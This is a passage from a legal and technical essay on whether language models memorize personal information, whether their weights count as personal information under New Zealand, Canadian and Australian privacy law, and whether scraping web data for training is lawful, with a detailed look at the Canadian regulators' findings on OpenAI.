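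The seller did not plant a canary, but a phone number's arbitrary digits make it similar to one. The test that Cooper and colleagues propose could therefore work here if the tester compared the seller's number with random numbers in the same format instead of numbers from later posts. A positive result would show that the model had trained on the number somewhere, possibly in a copy or a reply, but not that it had trained on the original post. That limitation would weaken a copyright claim about the post, but the result may be enough for a privacy complaint about the number.

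Researchers have since mostly accepted the criticism and changed the task. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden canaries and reports that, in one simulated configuration, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the model had trained on the text. That would still raise a 1-in-10,000 chance that the text was used to less than 1%, and the method has not been tested on a real model. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to identify a set of training records with a controlled risk of false identification, rather than establish with certainty whether any single record was used. When Banaei and colleagues imposed a comparable 5% limit on that risk, their basic test identified no documents, even in a pool where half were training data.

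*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that regulators could use membership tests to support a suspicion of unlawful training. This seems more realistic than using the tests as proof, which a regulator may not need. If it has the power to demand documents, it can follow up a suspicion by asking for the training data.

### Fine-tuned and medical models

The tests work much better on fine-tuned models, because those train on small datasets and often go through them several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text and used the original GPT-2 as the reference. Their test checks whether fine-tuning made the correct token more probable, looking only at places where the fine-tuned model predicted the wrong one. It identified 66.3% of the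 training passages at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. An attacker needs only the fine-tuned model's token probabilities and a copy of the original model, which is often downloadable.

The risk depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, detection on news articles fell from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama 2. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its helpline transcripts could considerably reduce its patients' exposure by choosing LoRA, though 17.6% is still high for health records.

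Removing names does not reliably prevent an attacker from telling whether clinical notes were used in training. *De-identification is not enough* describes a model trained on de-identified clinical notes to assign diagnosis codes. An attack on the model reached an AUC of 0.79 because the remaining text was distinctive enough for the attacker to recognize the notes.

All these figures are averages over many records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to each patient instead. They trained 200 diagnostic models on each of seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. Each model was trained on a random half of the patients, so they could compare the models that had trained on a given record with those that had not. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing,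 but they succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients.

Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin images, no record had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest. Unusual patients were the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to estimate breast density.

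These were diagnostic models, not chatbots, and an ordinary attacker would not have 200 models to work with. Knolle and colleagues also tried an attack that needs less compute, using a single reference model, on two public chest X-ray models and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Even those figures may overstate the attack's success, because the training and comparison records came from different hospitals and the attack may partly have been telling the hospitals apart.

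### When membership is itself personal information

Knowing that someone's data was in a web crawl reveals almost nothing about them, but knowing that it was among a clinic's patient records or a support forum's posts can reveal a great deal. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train it also learns that the person has cancer.

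*Algorithms that Remember* (2018) argues that under European law, information about whether a person's data is in a training set is personal data, however trivial it is. The same reading fits the New Zealand, Canadian and Australian statutes. "Jane Smith's record helped to train the clinic's model" is information about an identifiable individual, and it is also health information if the clinic treats only one condition. It is still personal information if its truth is in doubt, since the Australian definition expressly covers opinions and untrue information, and the Australian and New Zealand regulators treat even made-up details as personal information. A false positive from a membership test would therefore also be personal information, and it could do more harm than a true one by marking someone as a patient who never was. The regulators' positions on made-up details support this only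 by analogy, and it is unclear whether any regulator in the three countries has addressed membership tests specifically.

If the test needs Jane's whole clinic note, the tester learns nothing new, since anyone holding the note already knows that Jane is a patient. But in the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, which the attacker could get from another source.

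*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a test that needs even less. It gives a chatbot a person's name and a few clues, then uses only the chatbot's replies to judge whether it was trained on information about that person. The AUC for people reached 0.97. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone missing from its training data, which is doubtful because models can guess traits from a name. A positive result also wouldn't show where the information came from, so it could not establish that Jane was in the clinic's files.

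An insurer that ran such a test on an applicant would probably be collecting personal information under New Zealand's Act, which defines collecting as taking any step to seek or obtain it. The insurer would need a lawful purpose, would normally have to ask the applicant directly, and would have to take reasonable steps to check the result before relying on it. That last duty would be hard to meet because nearly all of the test's positive results are wrong. In Canada the insurer would generally need the applicant's consent, as it would in Australia if the result revealed a health condition. A neighbour who ran the same test at home out of curiosity might not be covered by any of the three laws.

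It is harder to say whether the clinic has disclosed anything. Its model only returned ordinary predictions, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia, and no single output showed that Jane was a patient. The insurer worked that out with its own reference models. But the clinic chose to let outsiders query a model trained on its patients, and it could have used an audit like that of Knolle and colleagues to find out which of them were exposed. The duty to protect records against unauthorized access seems to fit these facts better than the limits on disclosure, because it depends on whether the clinic took reasonable precautions, not on whether it revealed anything itself.

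## Does a trained model contain personal information in the eyes of the law?

None of the three statutes mentions model weights, and no court or regulator in New Zealand, Canada or Australia appears to have ruled on whether weights are personal information. If weights contain no personal information, privacy law applies to the gathering of training data and to the chatbot's replies, but not to the model file. If they contain someone's phone number, the developer holds that number for as long as it keeps the file, and so does everyone else with a copy. On the better reading, a model contains personal information about the people whose details someone could realistically recover from it, probably a small share of the people in its training data.

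### The statutory tests

Both New Zealand's Act and Canada's PIPEDA define personal information as information about an identifiable individual, and neither definition depends on how the information is stored. In *Gordon v Canada (Health)* (2008), the Federal Court held that information is about an identifiable individual if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person from it, alone or together with other available information. A journalist had asked Health Canada for its database of suspected adverse drug reactions, and the department released most of it but withheld the province each report came from. The court allowed this because a reader might combine the province with sources such as obituaries and identify the patient. The case concerned public-sector records, but the federal Privacy Commissioner applies the same test under PIPEDA.

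The test is hard to apply to weights. In *Gordon*, anyone with the database could read the reports, and the only doubt was whom they described. If a model produces the seller's number beside the seller's name, it is clear whose number it is, but uncertain whether the model will produce it at all. A court would therefore have to extend "serious possibility" from identifying the person to recovering the information. That extension would be new, though it seems natural, because nobody can identify the seller from a number they cannot get. A New Zealand tribunal would have even less guidance, since the Act does not define "identifiable".

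Australia's Privacy Act covers information or an opinion about a person who is identified or "reasonably identifiable", whether or not it is true or recorded in material form. But many of the duties apply only to information that an organization "holds". The OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts* (2022) explains that an organization holds information if it has possession or control of a record containing it, and that a record includes a document or an electronic device. The *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, Australia's general statute on interpretation, defines a document to include anything from which writing can be reproduced "with or without the aid of anything else". A weights file from which software can reproduce a forum post seems to meet that description, although the definition's drafters did not have language models in mind.

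The harder question in Australia is whether a model's weights are "about" anyone. The Federal Court of Australia considered the meaning of "about" in *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra* (2017). Ben Grubb, a customer of the phone company Telstra, had asked in 2013 for the data it held about his mobile service, including IP addresses and the cell towers that had handled his calls. The Privacy Commissioner ordered Telstra to provide the data, but a tribunal reversed the order. During the hearing, the tribunal's Deputy President compared the data to a garage's notes on replacing a car's reversing camera, which concern the mechanic's work and not the car's owner. The tribunal decided that Telstra's network data was "information about the service it provides to Mr Grubb but not about him".

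On appeal, the Commissioner argued that information is always about a person if someone could use it to identify them. The court rejected this because it would make the words "about an individual" redundant. But the Commissioner had not challenged the tribunal's conclusions about the network data, so the court never decided whether they were right. In *When is information about an individual*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expects the ruling to apply equally to the current definition, which Parliament has reworded since Grubb's request. The firm does not think the ruling narrowed the law much in practice, because a person needs to be only one of the subjects of the information. Mallesons, another law firm, reads the case the same way.

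If the seller asked for whatever a model contains about them, the information in question would be a phone number linked to a person, which seems clearly to be about that person. A developer could use *Telstra* to argue that weights are about how words follow one another, just as network data is about how calls reach their destination. This is persuasive for any single weight, such as 0.0137, but a customer file on a hard disk is about the customer even though the magnetic pattern that stores it concerns nobody. In *Telstra*, the court was content to consider all the information the customer had requested as a whole, not item by item.

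### The argument that weights hold nothing about anyone

OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts that its models do not contain or store copies of what they learned from. According to the regulators' findings, the company was explaining why it could not delete a person's information from a trained model. It said that training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any one document spreads through the model and nobody can isolate it afterwards. OpenAI also said that it has no index of which data changed which weights.

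Hamburg's data protection commissioner made a similar argument under European law in a July 2024 discussion paper. The commissioner reasoned that a name like Mia Müller enters a model as fragments that refer to nobody on their own, and that the weights record only how such fragments tend to relate to one another. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Denmark's regulator had already compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate conclusions.

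The comparison with statistics works well for some models. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area and distance to a station may contain only three numbers, too few to store anyone's address. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the weights of a linear regression as summary statistics of the training data. But large models have billions of weights, enough to retain details of individual records. The paper concludes that a trained model can lie anywhere between an aggregate result and a copy of the original records.

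### Copies, indexes and probabilities

OpenAI's account of training is accurate, but a document's influence can be spread over every weight and still be strong enough to reproduce the text. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, extracted nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from a commercial model. Personal details can be recovered in the same way. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab collected 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and gave a model called Pythia the text that came before each one in the original document. The version with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66, and a version with 160 million weights completed 2.7%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since Luo and colleagues showed that the preceding text can reveal much of an address, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

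The format also matters little in European law. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it. They compare the model's weights to JPEG and MP3 files, which nobody can read directly but which still count as personal data if they identify someone. The same reasoning fits the New Zealand and Canadian definitions, which do not depend on format.

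To support their argument, Nolte and colleagues edited the weights of a model called GPT-J so that it gave "Macron" instead of "Trump" as the last name of the US president. They take this to show that the model stores personal data. They chose a president to avoid exposing an ordinary person, but that name must have appeared in the training data an enormous number of times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model stores a phone number from one forum post.

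The lack of an index makes information in a model harder to find and delete, but none of the definitions of personal information requires one. OpenAI's training datasets have no index either. The company told the regulators that it would need custom-built searches to find one person in them, and the regulators still found that it had failed to give people access to their personal information there. A model is in one way easier to search than unsorted text, because a user can type a name and see what comes back.

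Nolte and colleagues answer the point about probabilities by noting that information does not have to be accurate to be personal data. This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a model from a random number generator, which would eventually produce the seller's phone number too, though nobody would say that it contains the number. The model in the earlier example, which gave each correct digit a probability of 42%, is about 100,000 times more likely than a random guess to produce the whole number. If nothing in the prompt hints at the digits, that difference comes from the training data.

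The randomness comes mostly from the software that picks each token, not from the weights, which stay the same between replies. If the nine wrong digits share the remaining 58% equally at each position, each has a probability of about 6.4%, so the correct digit is always the most probable. A chatbot that picks tokens according to their probabilities would produce the whole number about once in 1,000 replies, but someone who runs the model and always takes the most probable token would get it on the first attempt. How easily someone can recover the number therefore depends on their access to the model.

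### How easy does recovery have to be?

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Brännvall and colleagues' summary, a model trained on personal data is not anonymous if there is more than an insignificant chance that someone could extract even one person's data, either from the weights or by asking the model questions. This test rightly focuses on what people can extract rather than on how the model stores it. It is also very demanding, because the whole model fails if one person's data is exposed.

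A model that has memorized one person's information is not necessarily personal information about everyone in its training data. If a model has memorized the seller's number and nothing about the other forum members, only the seller has a claim to the information in it. Nolte and colleagues tend to describe the model itself as personal data, which blurs this distinction. In Canada, New Zealand and Australia, rights of access and correction belong to the person the information is about, so it makes more sense to ask what a model contains about a particular person than to classify the whole file.

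The Board's draft guidelines on anonymization, published for consultation in July 2026, include a useful test. It compares what someone could infer from data produced with a person's records with what they could infer from data produced without them, much as the counterfactual measure of memorization does. By that test, a correct guess at jane.smith@gmail.com does not rely on Jane Smith's data, but producing the seller's eight digits does rely on the seller's data.

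Whether a chatbot's output is personal information is a separate question from whether the model contains that information, though the debate often merges the two. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, at least the Australian and New Zealand regulators consider the output personal information. But a model trained without any text about that person might have invented the same conviction, so the output does not by itself prove that the model contained it.

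Under the draft guidelines, information "may be anonymous for some entities, but not for others", depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. An ordinary chatbot user could not tell the seller's number from the wrong ones, but a developer that keeps its training data can look it up. *Gordon* leads to a similar result because it takes account of other available information. The same weights could therefore be personal information when OpenAI holds them, even though a ChatGPT subscriber would struggle to get anything from them.

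Brännvall and colleagues warn that when a developer's test extracts nothing from a model, the test may only have been too weak. They give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it would flag about one by chance even if the model leaked nothing. A few extra flags would not stand out, so the test could miss leaks affecting several people in every thousand. The Board accepts tests only as evidence that a model resists the particular attacks tried.

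Storing a detail in a model is not necessarily as harmful as revealing it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that memorization is a form of processing that needs its own legal justification, and that the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original context. This view of harm suits principles-based laws, in which the steps an organization must take usually depend on the risk. A developer could owe some care for a detail that only an expert could extract and much more for one that the model reveals in ordinary conversation.

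### What copyright courts have decided

Copyright courts have dealt more directly with the question of what a model's weights contain, because copyright restricts copying. In November 2025, two courts reached seemingly opposite answers.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. But the regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed there only as probabilities. It found the match too long and detailed to be a coincidence. The judgment was open to appeal.

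A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claims about training and outputs, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it did not store Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

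The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that users could easily get the lyrics back out of the model, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. Together, the cases support deciding the question for each model and work, according to what someone can recover, rather than by a rule that weights always or never contain their training data.

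Neither decision binds a court in Wellington, Ottawa or Canberra, and copyright differs from privacy law in ways that can make it easier or harder to show that a model contains personal information. Copyright protects the wording of a text, so a model that has learned only the facts in a news story has not copied it. Privacy law protects facts about people, so a model that can state where the seller lives, in words found nowhere in its training data, may contain personal information without containing a copy of anything. But a phone number is short, so anyone claiming that a model has stored one would need to compare it carefully with numbers the model never saw, whereas the length of a song lyric is almost enough to rule out coincidence.

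### What the privacy regulators have and have not decided

The Canadian regulators came closest to ruling on this question but did not decide it. They recorded OpenAI's claim that its models store no copies of training data, but neither accepted nor rejected it. They could not easily have tested the claim, because OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems. Their findings describe weights as representing statistical relationships between words, and their conclusions on access, correction and deletion refer to personal information in training datasets and outputs, but not in weights.

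Other statements by the Canadian regulators, however, suggest that a trained model can contain personal information. In their December 2023 principles on generative AI, the federal, provincial and territorial authorities told developers to let people access or correct personal information "contained in an AI model". In the OpenAI case, the regulators recommended that the company "untrain" its models so that the models would no longer use or disclose information collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. This recommendation makes little sense unless the trained models still contained some of that information.

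Quebec's regulator came closest to saying that a trained model contains personal information. In explaining why Quebec's law applied, it wrote that OpenAI "continues to hold and use personal information concerning Quebec residents" to support the functionality of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A finished model runs without its training data, so the remark could refer to the weights. But in the same part of the report, the regulators also found that OpenAI had kept its training datasets and was still using them to train models, so the remark may refer only to those datasets. Since it was also made to establish jurisdiction, it is weak evidence that the regulator has classified weights as personal information.

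The Canadian regulators also suggested that information in OpenAI's training data may not be personal information if OpenAI cannot link it to one person, as with a mention of a common name. This argument would be stronger for a model's weights, which seldom preserve the surrounding details that show which John Smith a statement is about.

In Australia, the OAIC has not said whether weights are personal information. In its guidance for developers, it lists the security of AI models and training datasets among the matters they may need to consider, and advises them to assume that the Privacy Act applies when in doubt. This is advice about good practice, not an interpretation of the Act. Stephanie Otorepec, a director at the regulator, wrote in an accompanying post that developers should consider early on whether their model will involve the collection, storage, use or disclosure of personal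 information. Her advice to check whether a model will involve storage is consistent with a test based on recoverability. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner does not appear to have decided a case about weights. California's legislature has addressed the question more directly by amending its definition to cover AI systems that can output personal information.

### What follows if a model contains personal information

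After training ends, the developer would still have to protect the weights as it protects other records and justify how long it keeps them. These duties would continue after a model was retired from public use if the company kept the file. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which stops the public from querying them but does not by itself delete the weights. Giving the weights to another company could also be a disclosure of personal information.

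Nolte and colleagues argue that if anyone can download a model's weights, then under European law downloading the model, storing it, fine-tuning it and posting it on a platform like Hugging Face all count as processing personal data, and each needs a legal basis. Many thousands of people and companies do these things without considering that they might be handling personal information.

Suppose a Melbourne company with a turnover of A$50 million downloads a model that has memorized the seller's number. Under the Australian Act, an organization collects personal information only if it acquires the information for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication. In the OAIC's example, reading a newspaper article is not collection, but clipping and filing it is. Asking someone else's chatbot a question and keeping no record of the answer resembles reading the article. Saving the weights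 on the company's own server looks more like clipping and filing it, although the company did not choose the memorized information and does not know what it is.

The company might answer that freely downloadable weights are a "generally available publication", which the Act excludes from the meaning of "record". If so, the company would not "hold" the number, and many of the duties would not apply to it, though those on collection still would. In the OAIC's view, a website does not become a generally available publication merely because anybody can visit it. The answer depends on factors such as the site's prominence and the steps needed to reach the information. Getting one person's number out of a model file takes far more steps than opening a web page, so the exception seems a poor fit.

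If the company then uses the model to generate details about people, it may be collecting information a second time. The law firm Moray & Agnew (2026) reports that, under the OAIC's updated guidance, collection can include data an organization generates or infers with AI. This would apply even if the weights contained nothing about the person.

An Australian firm with a turnover below A$3 million is usually exempt from the Privacy Act, but not if it discloses personal information about others for a benefit without their consent. This exception was aimed at businesses such as sellers of marketing lists. If weights contain personal information, a small firm that fine-tunes a model on scraped profiles and sells copies might also be making such a disclosure, and could lose the exemption.

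New Zealand's Act would apply to a firm of any size, but its definition of collecting excludes receiving unsolicited information. A company that obtained a general-purpose model containing a stranger's phone number could reasonably say that it never sought the number. Once it held the number, it would still have to keep it secure and limit its use. In Canada, a company that downloaded the model for commercial purposes would face the consent requirement, and it could hardly ask permission from people whose identity it did not know. Someone who ran the same model at home purely for personal use would generally fall outside all three laws.

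Critics of the recoverability test argue that these results are a reason to reject it, because nobody can comply with duties toward people they cannot list. Nolte and colleagues reply that practical difficulty does not change what the law covers. For duties that require only reasonable steps, that reply is stronger in New Zealand, Canada and Australia than in Europe. For a company that downloads a model in good faith, reasonable steps might mean choosing a model whose developer filtered the training data, adding an output filter and acting on complaints. PIPEDA's consent requirement is less flexible, and a court may be reluctant to find that every Canadian business using an open model is breaking the law.

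The developer that releases the weights is in a different position, because it knows what it trained on and decides whether to release them. Brännvall and colleagues note that the provider of a query service can change the service's answers or shut it down, while released weights can be copied and examined without limit and never withdrawn. Anyone may obtain them, so the developer would have to consider what a determined stranger could recover, including with methods that do not exist yet. If the seller complained a year after the release, the developer could leave the number out of its next model, but every copy of the old one would still contain it.

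## Do these laws allow personal information to be scraped for training?

New Zealand's Privacy Act probably lets a developer scrape most open web pages without asking anyone, while Australia's requires consent to collect sensitive details. In Canada, the federal regulator and its counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec examined the same facts about OpenAI and reached different conclusions. Rules on collection can prevent problems that the other duties only manage afterwards, because a model cannot memorize information its developer never collected, and the developer does not have to secure, correct or delete it.

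### A legitimate purpose, but too much information

OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the three provincial regulators that publicly accessible web pages made up more than 99% of the text it used to pre-train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It collects these pages with its own crawler and from archives such as Common Crawl, which holds more than 250 billion pages. OpenAI removed duplicates, pirated material and adult sites, and for GPT-4 it also removed sites that exist mainly to list people's details. It kept social media and sites aimed at children, and the regulators thought it had probably kept discussion forums too. None of these steps would have removed the bicycle seller's post.

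Section 5(3) of PIPEDA allows an organization to handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. British Columbia and Alberta have a similar rule. Quebec requires a serious and legitimate reason for collecting information and limits collection to what is necessary. When the regulators applied these rules to OpenAI, they considered how sensitive the information was, whether the company had a real need for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked as well at a similar cost.

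All four regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose and that training a model requires varied, informal writing. The Quebec regulator also agreed that a model must learn how personal details fit into a sentence, partly so that it can recognize and refuse requests for private details. But the regulators rejected OpenAI's description of the personal information as "incidental". OpenAI had not targeted anyone, but its datasets necessarily included medical information, opinions on controversial subjects and information about children. They found the collection overbroad and therefore unlawful under all four statutes.

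The regulators' argument about alternatives is weaker than their others. After reading their preliminary report, OpenAI described a new tool that masks private people's identifying details before training. The regulators inferred that, with enough forethought, the company could have trained its earlier models less intrusively at a comparable cost. But a tool that exists now does not show what was feasible when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. A better reason for the finding is that OpenAI could always have excluded whole categories of site, though it would have lost some informal writing.

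The regulators recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, including social media and discussion forums. OpenAI did not commit to this step, but the federal office decided that the company's commitments met the intent of its recommendations. The masking tool works on text that OpenAI has already scraped, so it limits what a model can learn but not what the company collects.

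### Publicly accessible is not publicly available

PIPEDA generally requires consent even when the purpose is appropriate. OpenAI claimed it had implied consent, which is inferred from the circumstances when a person has not expressly agreed. It argued that models bring large public benefits, that it could not identify and contact everyone mentioned in its data, and that people who post on the open web without restrictions expect less privacy.

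OpenAI did not have valid consent to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scraped text. The regulators agreed that people whose information is publicly available online expect less privacy, but not that they expect none. A search engine helps readers find a page, whereas ChatGPT produces new text that may contain false statements about people. Hardly anyone knew of the technology when OpenAI trained the early models, and some of the posts were decades old. Editing or deleting a social media profile does not change a copy that has already been scraped. The datasets also contained sensitive information, for which organizations generally need express consent.

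PIPEDA has an exception to the consent requirement for "publicly available" information, but a regulation limits the term to sources such as telephone directories, some public registries, and publications such as books and newspapers where the person provided the information. The seller's number would qualify if it appeared in a phone book whose subscribers could refuse a listing, but not merely because it was posted on a public forum. OpenAI did not claim the exception for its web data, though it suggested that some licensed news archives might qualify. Licensed data made up less than 1% of the total.

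### Clearview AI and the meaning of "publication"

The courts have tested the narrow definition in cases about Clearview AI, an American company that scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition service for police. The four Canadian regulators investigated Clearview jointly, and the company challenged the three provincial regulators' orders. Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* describes the 2025 Alberta judgment.

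Alberta's consent exemption covered information in a publication, "including, but not limited to" magazines, books and newspapers. Justice Feasby held that the province's commissioner had reasonably read this as excluding social media. But on that reading, a search engine would also need consent from the people named on the pages it indexes. Feasby found that requirement an unjustified limit on freedom of expression and struck out the list of examples, so "publication" now means "something that has been intentionally made public".

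Clearview still lost because Alberta's statute separately requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the judge upheld the commissioner's conclusion that Clearview's purpose was not appropriate. The company had made permanent biometric records from people's photographs, including children's, for commercial gain. Unlike the definition of a publication, this requirement distinguishes between a search engine and a face database that use the same pictures.

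Scassa, a law professor, thinks that Feasby might well find that scraping for generative AI falls within the wider exception and serves an appropriate purpose. But the judge left in place the condition that it must be reasonable to assume that the person provided the information. The seller's own advertisement could meet this condition, but another user's reply accusing the seller, by name, of dealing in stolen bicycles would not. A crawler copies both, and the OpenAI findings rely on this condition in concluding that indiscriminate scraping would not qualify for the exception in Alberta.

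The dispute is not over. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* page lists an appeal scheduled for 9 October 2026, and there seems to be no ruling yet. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia ruled against Clearview in February, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). According to the law firm Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the court held that the commissioner had reasonably found that the images were not publicly available. Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, with filings continuing into June. Quebec's court had not ruled on the merits by April, according to *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026).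 For now, "publicly available" seems to have a broader meaning in Alberta than in British Columbia.

### Why the Canadian regulators split on consent

The four regulators agreed that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but disagreed about whether it had since fixed the problem. "Conditionally resolved" in the table means that a regulator accepted OpenAI's commitments and will check that it keeps them.

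| Statute | When consent can exist without an express "yes" | Outcome for scraped data |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (federal) | Implied consent, depending on sensitivity and reasonable expectations | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia, section 8 | The purpose is obvious and the person voluntarily gives the organization the information for it, or the person receives notice and does not decline | Unresolved |
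| Alberta, section 8 | The person voluntarily and reasonably gives the organization the information for the purpose, or receives notice and does not decline | Unresolved |
| Quebec, sections 6, 8, 8.3 and 13 | The person provides the information after learning the purposes; collection from others generally needs consent | Unresolved |

The federal office concluded that OpenAI may rely on implied consent if it has significantly reduced the risk to privacy. It reasoned that the masking tool and other safeguards would greatly reduce the sensitive information used to train newer models, and that many people have now used chatbots and have some idea of how companies train them. It also relied on a recent Supreme Court of Canada decision favouring "dynamic" interpretation, under which a statute's words can apply to technology its drafters did not foresee.

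British Columbia and Alberta could not follow this route because their statutes specify what must have happened between the person and the organization. The bicycle seller gave a phone number to forum readers who might want a bicycle, not to OpenAI for training. Safer training and a better-informed public do not change that. Consent by notice would require OpenAI to give the seller an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to decline, but OpenAI says it cannot notify people individually.

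The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) states that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data under the two provinces' laws. Both regulators declined to rule on newer models, which they had not examined.

Alberta's statute offers one possible way around the problem. If someone consents to one organization disclosing their information to another for a particular purpose, the statute treats them as also consenting to the second organization collecting it for that purpose. A forum could ask its members to let it pass their posts to AI developers for training, and a developer could then license the archive. The consent would cover only what members write about themselves.

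Quebec's regulator objected mainly to OpenAI's lack of evidence. It was willing to accept that a well-informed person knows that others may reuse what they publish online, and that a site's terms might inform users well enough for training to be lawful. But this depends on the site, the user's age and who wrote the post, and OpenAI had not documented any of it. The regulator said OpenAI should not collect information if it is unsure whether a third party had permission to publish it. In principle, a developer that checked its sources could satisfy Quebec's law, though checking billions of pages would be a huge task.

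OpenAI also argued that its training fell within Quebec's exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material. The regulator agreed that the exception might cover licensed newspaper archives, but not the web in general or ChatGPT itself. Journalism involves original work and a discipline of describing facts fairly and accurately, while a chatbot calculates likely words in answer to one person's question.

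### Can later expectations justify using older posts?

The federal conclusion has practical appeal because nobody can ask permission from everyone mentioned on billions of pages, and the courts have told regulators to interpret PIPEDA with common sense. But although a lower risk of harm is a reason to permit a practice, it doesn't show that anyone agreed to it.

PIPEDA requires consent to an organization's collection and use of information, so the expectations that matter may be those people have when their posts are scraped, not when they wrote them. If a crawler visits the forum today, the seller has had four years since ChatGPT's release to take the post down, and leaving it up might suggest acceptance.

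This inference is weak for most old posts. The seller may have forgotten the post or lost the password, and other users may have quoted the number in replies that the seller cannot delete. The regulators noted that few people read or understand terms of service, and that people who do not know they can opt out may not have consented at all. Under section 6.1 of PIPEDA, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. A person can know that chatbots learn from the web without understanding that one might give their phone number to a stranger.

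The argument for implied consent fails for pages that disappeared before the public knew about chatbots. OpenAI keeps its raw crawls to train successive models, and the regulators thought these probably include pages their owners have since changed or removed. Someone who deleted a post in 2021 did what they could to withdraw it. The regulators jointly recommended that OpenAI not train new models on information it had collected without consent, but OpenAI's listed commitments do not include this. The federal office accepted implied consent for "future models" without distinguishing newly scraped text from old.

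Posts by other people are an even harder problem. The federal office acknowledged that future datasets will probably contain information that others posted without the person's knowledge, and accepted this because the amount may be small. But a small share of trillions of words can include information about many people, none of whom did anything from which a company could infer consent. If a former partner posts someone's address, that person has not consented to its use in training, even if the public is now more aware of AI.

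The reasoning is also somewhat circular. People expect scraping largely because companies did it without valid consent and then released popular products. If that awareness can count as consent, a company that breaks the rules quickly and publicly enough may end up better off than one that waits.

The federal regulator has in effect permitted training because the benefits outweigh a reduced risk. That reasoning is closer to Europe's "legitimate interests" ground than to consent. Before the OpenAI findings, Scassa argued that a legitimate interests exception would suit AI training better, particularly alongside stronger governance duties, but PIPEDA has no exception that broad. Dynamic interpretation can help apply the word "consent" to new technology, but it does not obviously allow a regulator to find consent where the person never knew the information was online.

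### Conversations with the chatbot

OpenAI should be able to get consent more easily from ChatGPT's own users, since it deals with them directly. It used some of their conversations to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after separating them from user accounts and filtering out certain identifiers. The regulators found this use proportionate. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the filter missed sensitive information, such as opinions and health conditions, and few users at the time would have expected their conversations to be used this way.

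OpenAI displayed its notice about training only once, and people using the free version without an account saw it after they had sent their first message. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. A negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The federal office accepted implied consent for newer models here too, but the Alberta and British Columbia regulators made no finding on the recent changes.

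Quebec's regulator reviewed the screens and decided that account holders and app users had received enough information, but users of the free web version had not. OpenAI has promised to show those users the notice before their first message.
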